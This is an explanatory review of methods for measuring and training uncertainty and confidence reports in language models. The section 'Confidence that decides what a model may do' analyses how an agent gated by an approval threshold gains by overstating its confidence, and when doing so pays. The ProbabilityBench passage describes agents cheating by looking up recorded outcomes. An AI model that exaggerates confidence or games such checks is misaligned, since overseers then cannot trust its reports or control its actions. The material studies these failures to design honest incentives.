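Samples do not automatically reveal even the model's own belief. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out that treating an answer's frequency as the model's confidence requires an assumption, which they call sampling faithfulness. The frequency depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. If a model gives two one-word answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes their frequencies to 69% and 31% without changing what the model knows.

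### Grouping answers by meaning

Wording is another source of variation. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy* to remove it. The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates the entropy over the groups. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. Suppose that, of ten answers, four are "Paris", three are "It's Paris" and three are "France's capital is Paris". Treating each wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of 1.57 bits, while the semantic entropy is 0.

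In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and tasks, using ten samples per question. It predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning and 0.698 for asking the model whether its answer was true. They marked the answers against fixed references, which suits a measure that works best when a question has only one right answer.

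"Paris" and "Rome" mean different things, so an even split between them has a semantic entropy of 1 bit for both of the requests above. Judging what counts as the same answer can also be hard. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, the method treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers and wrongly flagged a correct date. *Beyond Semantic Equivalence* (2026) gives the similar case of "in the 1920s" and "in the early 20th century", where the first implies the second but not vice versa.

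Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the method also misses errors a model makes consistently. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that when all the samples have the same meaning, nearly half of the answers are wrong in some data sets.

### Clarifying the question

Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, vary the question instead of the model. One language model writes several clarified versions of the question, and another answers each version repeatedly. If $C$ is the clarification and $Y$ the answer, the entropy of all the answers together splits into

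$$H(Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;C)}_{\text{ambiguity}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_C\big[H(Y\mid C)\big]}_{\text{remaining uncertainty}}.$$

The first term measures how much the answers differ between clarifications, and the second measures how much they vary within each one. Hou and colleagues treat the second term as epistemic because they assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The table applies the method to three questions that a model answers with "Paris" and "Rome" equally often.

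| Question | Source of the split | Ambiguity term | Remaining term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "What is the capital?" | The user may mean France or Italy | 1 bit | 0 |
| "What is the capital of Italy?" | The model does not know | 0 | 1 bit |
| "Name a European capital" | Both answers are good | 0 | 1 bit |

The method separates ambiguous questions from hard ones, but it counts free choice among acceptable answers as ignorance. "Name a European capital" has many correct answers and needs no clarification, so the method attributes variation in the model's answers to a lack of knowledge.

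Hou and colleagues tested how well the ambiguity term identifies ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, a data set of real search queries. With GPT-4 writing the clarifications and GPT-3.5 answering, the AUROC was 0.72, compared with 0.55 for semantic entropy. It rose to 0.90 when they used the data set's own clarifications, so the main weakness was that GPT-4 missed some possible meanings.

Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Answers to Interpretations* against using a model's answers at all to detect ambiguity. If somebody asks when the series *The Office* ended, a model that knows only the American version's final date might give it for the British version too. The answers then agree, so comparing them doesn't reveal the ambiguity. Conversely, a model may answer two equivalent clarifications differently because of their wording, which makes the question falsely appear ambiguous.

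Their alternative groups the clarifications themselves by meaning and calculates the entropy over the groups, optionally weighted by how likely each meaning is. The weighted version had an average AUROC of 0.633 over three data sets, compared with 0.609 for the best method that uses answers. The two approaches were almost equal on AmbigQA, and the gain came mostly from a set of database requests, where even a clear request has many correct answers because people can write the same query in different ways. Leaving out the answers also cut the amount of generated text by a factor of 4 to 26.

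Nahum and colleagues also kept the clarifications fixed and replaced the answering model with a smaller one from the same family. On AmbigQA, the AUROC of an answer-based method fell by up to 4.2 points (on a scale of 100), although the questions were as ambiguous as before. This is good evidence that the method's scores depend partly on what the model knows. They report that their own measure correlates less with estimates of epistemic uncertainty, but this is weaker evidence, because even perfect measures of ambiguity and ignorance would correlate if questions on obscure topics tend to be vaguely worded.

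The new method measures only ambiguity. A developer who also wants to know about the model's ignorance still needs its answers.

### Showing the model an earlier answer

If a model hasn't learned the capital of Italy, seeing an earlier answer of "Rome" may make it more likely to repeat that answer. If any European capital is acceptable, an earlier "Rome" shouldn't change the probabilities. In 2024, Yadkori and colleagues used this difference to measure epistemic uncertainty. They prompt the model repeatedly, including its earlier answers each time, and calculate the mutual information between the answers. Suppose a model answers Paris and Rome equally often. If it always repeats the earlier answer, the only pairs are Paris–Paris and Rome–Rome, and the mutual information is 1 bit. If the earlier answer has no effect, all four pairs are equally common and the mutual information is 0.

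The calculation resembles the one in pair training, but here the model produces both answers, and it has not been trained on real pairs to learn how strongly to react to the first. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) write in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that the test assumes aleatoric uncertainty shows up as insensitivity to context.

This assumption can fail in two ways. A model that has just seen "Rome" as an example of a European capital may switch to "Paris" to avoid repeating itself. The pairs are then always Paris–Rome or Rome–Paris, and the mutual information is again 1 bit, even though the model is not ignorant of anything. Conversely, the mutual information would be 0 for a model that doesn't know Italy's capital but ignores the earlier answer.

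Staliūnaitė and colleagues measured how well various scores distinguish ambiguous questions from clear ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on AmbigQA, the iterated-prompt score and semantic entropy both had an AUROC of 0.54, close to chance. A measure that ignores ambiguity should score near chance on this task, but semantic entropy did so without any attempt to exclude ambiguity. The result therefore doesn't show that iterated prompting removed its effect.

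In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) apply a similar test to the next token, which is a word or part of one. Many different tokens could follow "Vänern is", but the token after "Vänern is the largest lake in" is nearly fixed. They show the model the text with one of its own candidate tokens added, then a marker for a new document, then the original text again. If adding any of the candidates makes the new prediction much more certain, they take the original uncertainty to be epistemic.

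In a first experiment, a small model learned to respond correctly to an answer in its prompt, copying it when the question had a fixed answer and ignoring it when the answer was drawn at random each time. The model was trained on artificial questions whose first bit indicated which kind they were. It could learn the difference because some training prompts already contained the target question with an answer, so it saw repeated outcomes. Ordinary text makes this learning possible only when several accounts of the same thing appear close together.

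The results on real text were modest. Ahdritz and colleagues judged the test against a larger model's certainty. For LLaMA 7B, the test had an AUROC of about 0.70, compared with about 0.55 for the entropy of the original prediction. The test's AUROC fell to 0.61 for LLaMA 30B, and for three models from the Pythia family, the test did no better than entropy. Leaving out the document marker reduced the AUROC for LLaMA 7B to 0.56, which suggests that the test depends heavily on how models treat repeated text.

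### Comparing the model with a better one

The larger model can also supply training labels. When LLaMA 7B is uncertain about the next token, Ahdritz and colleagues check whether LLaMA 65B is nearly certain. They label the small model's uncertainty epistemic if it is, and aleatoric if the large model is uncertain too. They then train a linear classifier to predict this label from the small model's internal activations.

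On new Wikipedia articles, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.93 for tokens on which the small model's entropy was between 2 and 3 bits. The exact entropy alone gave 0.54 on the same tokens. A classifier trained on Wikipedia still reached 0.79 on computer code. These figures leave out tokens for which the large model was only moderately confident. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

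This method avoids the limit on single outcomes because the large model provides a whole distribution for each case as an estimate of the true probabilities. However, the labels are only as good as the large model. If neither model knows a fact, the method counts the uncertainty as aleatoric. The experiment still shows that the small model's activations contain information about what is knowable that its output probabilities do not reveal.

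Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, compare a model with an ideally prompted version of itself. They use the same split of the log loss as Tomov and colleagues, with the ideal version in place of $p^*$. The two versions share all their weights and differ only in their internal activations. If $h$ and $h^*$ are the final activations and $W$ is the matrix that turns them into scores for each token, the epistemic part is at most

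$$2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|.$$

Nobody knows the ideal prompt, so Bakman and colleagues guess which differences matter. For questions about a supplied document, they choose three features: relying on the document, understanding it, and being honest. They use a few labelled examples to find a direction in the model's activations for each feature, then combine the three into an uncertainty score.

They evaluate the score by rejecting the most uncertain answers and measuring how much better the remaining ones are. The *prediction rejection ratio* is 1 if the score ranks answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than rejecting answers at random. Their method beat other trained detectors by up to 0.13. But the ratio measures how well the score predicts errors, not whether it ignores aleatoric uncertainty. The theory also has a gap, because even the ideally prompted model would lack a fact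 that is in neither the document nor the model's weights.

### How to test the measures

Most evaluations test whether a score predicts errors on questions with one right answer, where spread and ignorance usually go together. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues wrote 539 sets of three related questions to separate the two (*Why Don't You Know?*, 2026). In each set, one question has a single answer, another has several acceptable answers, and the third lacks a detail needed to answer it. A response to an incomplete question counts as correct only if the model asks for clarification. The table gives prediction rejection ratios averaged over five models, none of them a reasoning model.

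| Score | One answer | Several answers | One answer, plus incomplete questions | All three types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Stated confidence | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

All 16 uncertainty scores tested got worse both on questions with several right answers and on questions that lack a detail, but for different reasons. When several answers are right, the model spreads its probability over them, so each correct answer looks doubtful. When a question lacks a detail, the models almost never ask about it. They pick one meaning and answer consistently, so they look more certain than when they are simply wrong. *MAQA* (2024) also found that uncertainty scores lost more accuracy on questions with several answers than on ambiguous ones.

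The performance of stated confidence fell most when several answers were acceptable. In principle, having several acceptable answers should not matter, because each answer is still either right or wrong. Stated confidence remained competitive for GPT-4.1 but collapsed for Llama-3.3-70B, so the fault is in how some models report confidence, and a calibration reward could address it.

Knowing which questions are ambiguous helps when ambiguity makes an uncertainty score misleading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues gave an error predictor this information, either from human labels or from a model's estimate. For some uncertainty scores, adding it raised the prediction rejection ratio by more than 0.10.

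Measuring a model's distance from the truth is harder, because it requires a true distribution of answers. Tomov and colleagues estimate one by counting how often each answer appears in text together with the question's key words. For a question asking for the name of a princess in *Frozen*, they count 188 passages for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives 67% and 33%. They found that existing uncertainty measures were close to random at identifying a model's errors on questions with several acceptable answers.

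The result supports their theory, but the definition of error is debatable. Under this definition, a model that knows both princesses and names Elsa 99% of the time has an error of about 1.3 bits, more than the 1 bit for a model that can't decide between Paris and Rome as the capital of Italy. The definition suits a model meant to imitate the text, but a user who wants the name of one princess loses nothing by always hearing "Elsa".

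Simulations avoid the need to estimate true probabilities. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) generate short reports about imaginary companies, scientific papers and AI agents. Hidden factors determine each outcome, and the report reveals only some of them, so the exact probability of the outcome given the report is known. For instance, one company has a 12.3% chance of default.

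For each test case, Dai and colleagues gave each of 16 models 25 example reports with their outcomes, and compared the model's stated probability with the exact one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was closest on companies and AI agents, and GPT-5.6 Terra was closest on papers. Researchers can also use the exact probabilities to detect cheating. An agent that looks up the recorded outcomes gets every test case right, but its expected accuracy, calculated from the exact probabilities, is below the best anyone could achieve from the reports.

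The benchmark measures the error in a model's probabilities without requiring the model to estimate that error. A developer could add this requirement and score the estimate using the true probability, which can be calculated in a simulation. The score would not show whether honesty learned this way carries over to real companies.

Another possible test is coherence, which can be checked without knowing the true distribution. Matta and colleagues compared a model's answers to two-step questions with its answers to the second step alone, after giving it the answer to the first. The second step can't be harder than the whole question, yet the model's samples agreed less on it in 31% of cases. With only 16 samples per question, some of these cases must be due to chance.

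*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can be calibrated at each step without being calibrated for the whole task. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success, the task succeeds 35% of the time when the errors are independent and 90% of the time when all the steps succeed or fail together. In the paper's tests of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

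A developer can often restart an agent from the same point in a test environment many times and measure its success rate. The agent's confidence is meant to predict that rate.

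## Does a well-scored confidence report show what the model believes?

Under a strictly proper score, an honest statement of confidence has the best expected score. To conclude that a model trained on such a score reports honestly, we need four more premises:

- **Belief:** The model contains something that counts as its own probability of being right.
- **Optimisation:** Training finds the report with the best expected score.
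- **Isolation:** The report affects nothing else that training rewards.
- **Deployment:** The questions and incentives in use resemble those in training.

A good score does not establish the first premise. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in every arithmetic answer and 40% in every answer about obscure films, because those were its success rates in training. The model is well calibrated, but it would still state 90% for a sum on which its internal calculation had plainly gone wrong. Optimisation can also fail. Training with ConfTuner left Qwen2.5-7B badly overconfident on the kind of question used in training.

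### Rewards for sounding confident

The isolation premise fails if raters prefer confident answers and training rewards what raters prefer. Suppose the reward is a Brier score (with the sign reversed) plus a bonus of $b$ times the stated confidence $r$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$-(r-p)^2 - p(1-p) + br.$$

The slope of the expected reward, $-2(r-p) + b$, is zero at $r = p + b/2$. With $b = 0.2$, the best report is 10 percentage points too high, so someone who is 50% sure maximizes their expected reward by saying 60%. The exaggeration worsens the expected Brier score by 0.01 but adds 0.02 to the bonus.

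If we knew $b$, we could subtract $b/2$ from each report, but this wouldn't recover probabilities above 90%, which would all have been reported as 100%. When the bonus comes from raters' tastes, its size isn't published and may differ between questions. The same bonus distorts reports less under the log loss, measured in nats. The best report then satisfies $r - p = b\,r(1-r)$, so 50% becomes 55%, 95% becomes about 96%, and no probability below 100% is reported as 100%.

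Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026) show in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* that adding a smooth, non-constant bonus that depends only on the report to a strictly proper score always destroys strict properness. At the honest report, the expected score has zero slope, so the slope of the expected total reward equals the slope of the bonus. Honesty can be best for every $p$ only if the bonus has zero slope everywhere, which means it is constant.

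### Confidence that decides what a model may do

Lovén and colleagues are mainly concerned with systems that use a model's confidence to decide how much it may do alone. For example, a coding agent might be allowed to apply a change without review if it states at least 90% confidence. In their model, an agent chooses an action and reports a confidence $r$, and an overseer approves the action with probability $q(r)$. The agent's payoff is

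$$w_C\,S(r,p) + w_A\,q(r)\,R,$$

where $S$ is a strictly proper score, $p$ is the action's chance of success, $R$ is its value to the agent, and the weights $w_C$ and $w_A$ set the importance of calibration and approval. They assume that the agent knows $p$ and the overseer does not. They also assume that on some tasks the most useful action has a $p$ below the approval threshold. Calibration here has a strict meaning, that $r$ equals $p$ for every action.

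Their trilemma is that no agent can always choose the most useful action, always report $p$, and always get approval. If the most useful action has an 80% chance of success and the overseer's approval threshold is 90%, an honest agent reports 80% and the overseer refuses. With a sharp threshold, the agent can achieve any two of the three by giving up the other. It can accept the refusal, exaggerate, or choose a safer, less useful action if there is one.

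Taken alone, the theorem says little more than that a threshold sometimes stops an honest agent, which is what a threshold is for. The conditions under which exaggeration pays are more informative. Under the Brier score, raising the report from $p$ to a threshold $t$ costs $w_C(t-p)^2$ and gains $w_A R$, so it pays whenever

$$(t-p)^2 < \frac{w_A R}{w_C}.$$

If the right-hand side is 0.04, an agent facing a 90% threshold will report 90% for every action with a chance of success between 70% and 90%.

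An overseer who knows the stakes can allow for this. To approve only actions with at least a 70% chance of success, the overseer can set the threshold for reported confidence at 90%, and exactly those actions will pass even though many of the reports are false. This works only if the stakes are the same for every task and no higher than 0.09. At higher stakes, some agents whose confidence is below 70% would report even 100%. Checking reports against results is slow. By the bound that Lovén and colleagues use, detecting an exaggeration of 10 percentage points with error rates of 5% takes about 600 outcomes, while detecting an exaggeration of one point takes about 60,000.

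The incentive to exaggerate depends on the assumption that approval never lowers the agent's reward. $R$ is never negative, so the agent gains from approval even when its action will probably fail. A developer could instead reward an approved success with $1-t$ and penalize an approved failure by $t$, as in Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets. The expected reward from approval is then $p - t$, so the agent benefits from approval exactly when an honest report would obtain it, and honesty remains the unique best report. The overseer would still refuse some honest agents, so the trilemma still holds, but those agents would no longer gain by lying. Lovén and colleagues assume that a designer cannot change the agent's stake in approval. That reasonably describes some pressures on a deployed system, but in training the developer chooses the rewards.

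They suggest using one model to act and another to report the confidence, with the second rewarded only for accuracy. This requires the second model to have as much information about the chance of success as the first.

Their experiment tests the formula more than training. They drew up to 32 answers from Qwen2.5-7B for each of 100 tasks and picked the one with the highest score under the formula. With 32 answers, the selected ones had a Brier score 41% worse when approval had four times the weight of calibration than when approval had no weight, and two other models also did worse. But a rule that rewards crossing a threshold will naturally select more answers that cross it. They also measured confidence as an average of token probabilities, because the model's stated confidence varied too little to be useful. In an earlier run, it was 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the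 other 7%.

Whether training leads the model to exaggerate depends on how sharp the approval threshold is. If approval becomes steadily more likely as confidence rises, even a small exaggeration increases the expected reward, so gradient-based training moves the model away from honesty. If the threshold is sharp, an exaggeration reduces the expected reward unless it lifts the report to the threshold. A model whose reports vary little may then stay honest because, during training, it never produces the exaggerated report that would get a higher reward.

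### Calibration by averaging

An agent can escape the trilemma under the ordinary definition of calibration, which only requires stated probabilities to match observed frequencies. An agent that always reports its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, and it always gets approval if that average is above the threshold. Lovén and colleagues point out that such reports defeat the purpose of the threshold because they contain no information about the particular action.

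Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being right on half its answers and a 50% chance on the other half. If it always states 70%, its calibration error is zero and its expected Brier score is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. If it states 90% for the first half and 50% for the second, its calibration error is still zero, but its expected Brier score falls to the average of 0.09 and 0.25, which is 0.17. As with the coin beliefs, the difference of 0.04 is the variance of the chances around their average. A proper score therefore rewards a model for using any information about which of its answers are more likely to be right. But distinguishing answers with a 68% chance from equally common ones with a 72% chance improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0004, so training may well stop before a model learns to make such fine distinctions.

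In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions with the same reward as RLCR, correctness minus the Brier score. Its calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049. It answered 35.8% of the test questions correctly, so always stating 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.23. The trained model's score was lower, at 0.166, so it had learned more than its average accuracy.

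A good Brier score doesn't show what the model based its confidence on. The model may have detected that it failed to recall a fact, or it may have noticed that the question was about an obscure film. Anyone who has seen the model's past results could also use the film's obscurity to estimate whether the model's answer was right.

### Does a model predict its own correctness best?

If a model has private information about its own answers, it should predict their correctness better than another model trained on the same records. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Generalized Correctness Models* with Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each model answered questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, and a grader marked the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned both models on about 10,000 of these records to predict whether a given model's answer was right, and tested them on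 about 3,500 others. In one version the predictor saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the answer. The table gives the AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Whose answers | Predictor | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen predicted Llama's correctness slightly better than Llama did from the question alone, and much better when it saw the answer. Xiao and colleagues attribute the larger gap to Qwen's greater knowledge, which lets it check the answer. For predictions from the question alone, they highlight accuracies of 77.6% for Llama and 78.2% for Qwen. These figures are weak evidence, because Llama gets about 78% of the questions right, so always predicting "right" would do as well. The AUROC, which doesn't reward always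 predicting "right", supports the same conclusion.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one small model, Qwen3-8B, on the combined records of eight models. It predicted Llama3-70B's correctness with an AUROC of 0.849, compared with 0.584 for Llama's own untrained judgement of its answers. This is encouraging for using one model to act and another to state confidence, since the model stating confidence evidently need not be the one that answered.

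Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, argue that such comparisons can hide self-access. Models of similar size tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so a sign that one model knows the answer is also a good sign that another does. The three models they studied, with seven to nine billion parameters, agreed in this way on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions.

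To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' activations after the models had read a question. Each probe predicted whether a particular model would answer correctly, using either that model's activations or another's. On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The researchers then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There, probes using a model's own activations did better in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of factual questions. The advantage was near zero in the early layers and grew in later ones, as one would expect if it came from the model's attempt to retrieve a fact. The probes showed no such advantage on maths questions.

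The effect is small. When Ashuach and colleagues added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison, the average advantage on factual questions ranged from zero to 0.034 in AUROC. By their figures, even the probes on a model's own activations averaged only about 0.5 to 0.57 on these questions. The test also disadvantages the other model's probe, because any sign of whether the other model knows the answer is misleading on every question where the two models disagree. But this disadvantage exists only if the other model's activations contain such a sign, which would itself be evidence of self-access.

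So a model's activations contain some private information about factual recall, but this doesn't show that the model can report it. Ashuach and colleagues describe more direct evidence from Binder and colleagues, who trained each model on records of its own behaviour. These models predicted their own hypothetical choices more accurately than other models predicted them, but often only in simple settings.

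### Stated confidence and internal signals

Many researchers have trained probes to detect from a model's activations whether its answer is right. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asks whether such probes detect truth or the model's opinion. The two usually agree, so Lu collected cases in which they conflict. Four models with up to 14 billion parameters answered each of a set of questions about maths and film actors eight times. Lu kept the questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, then asked the model whether it believed each answer, keeping only clear verdicts. This produced right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed.

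Lu took the activations from the end of each answer, before the model was asked for a verdict. A signal fitted only to separate right answers from wrong in one subject, maths or films, tended in the other subject to rank wrong answers the model had endorsed above right answers it had rejected. This happened in all eight comparisons. A signal fitted to the model's verdicts also carried over between the two subjects in every model.

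These results support the belief premise, because the activations contain information that predicts the model's later opinion even when that opinion is false. They also show why a confidence report can be honest but inaccurate. A model that endorses a wrong answer meets the belief standard by stating high confidence, and a calibration reward can correct that confidence only if the model has some other clue that the answer is doubtful. The cases are unusual by design, so they do not show how often this happens.

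In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) compared several ways of reporting the same uncertainty. They gave Qwen3-4B short stories and asked a question about each. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box but not in the white one, and the question is whether it is in the blue box. On 300 stories that left the answer open, the model was wrongly certain 14% of the time when it could use a word such as "might", 27% when it could say "I don't know", and 80% when it gave a score from 1 to 5.

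They then looked inside the network for features, which are patterns of activation, that were more active in the uncertain stories and pushed the model towards words like "might". Suppressing the top 20 reduced the share of correct "uncertain" wordings from 99% to 0%. Tripling their strength had very different effects on errors in the three formats:

| Way of reporting | Errors before | Errors corrected |
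|---|---|---|
| Words such as "might" | 34 | 32 |
| "I don't know" | 82 | 30 |
| Score from 1 to 5 | 241 | 1 |

The features that control the model's wording therefore have almost no effect on the number it reports. Part of the gap may come from the prompt, since a model could reasonably give a 5 if it is certain that the answer is unknown. The experiment also covers only one small model, without reasoning or calibration training. Still, it changes the internal signal and checks whether the report follows, which tests the link between belief and report in a way that no score can.

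Calibration training may strengthen this link. Guo and colleagues examined the activations at the point where their model writes its confidence. Before training, the model mostly gave high confidence to both right and wrong answers. After training, the later layers mapped many wrong answers to low confidence, while the model's internal representations stayed largely the same. They conclude that training sharpened an existing signal. This agrees with the finding that, in a model without calibration training, token probabilities predicted errors better than stated confidence did. But their evidence is correlational, and an intervention like Mazzaccara and colleagues' on the trained model would be a stronger test.

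### When the task changes

RLCR models were much less well calibrated on unfamiliar kinds of questions than on those they had trained on. They may have become worse at ranking their answers by how likely they were to be correct, or they may have ranked them just as well but given confidence scores that were too high or too low. Xiao and colleagues' results help to separate these possibilities. Their shared predictor, trained only on MMLU, ranked answers to trivia questions as well as a predictor trained on trivia (AUROC of 0.896 versus 0.895), but its calibration error was much higher (0.105 versus 0.023). Adjusting the scale of its scores with 5% of the trivia data reduced the error to 0.031. This remedy requires some graded answers from the new task, and it would not help a model that had lost the ability to rank its answers.

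Confidence expressed in words has a similar problem. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) let each model have its own vocabulary, so "perhaps" may mean 90% confidence as long as the model always uses it that way. They tested 13 models on 11 data sets and estimated a model's confidence in each sentence by checking how often further samples contradicted it. For each hedging phrase, they averaged this confidence on one part of a data set and used the average to predict the confidence behind the same phrase elsewhere.

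The predictions were off by an average of 0.08 to 0.16 within the same task, depending on the model, and by 0.12 to 0.29 across tasks. The order of the phrases seemed more stable, but mainly because it included sentences without any hedge. When Liu and Cohan left these out, the average rank correlation between tasks for Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Agreement among samples is an imperfect measure of belief. Even so, a user who has learned what "I think" means in a model's trivia answers can't assume that it means the same in its medical answers.
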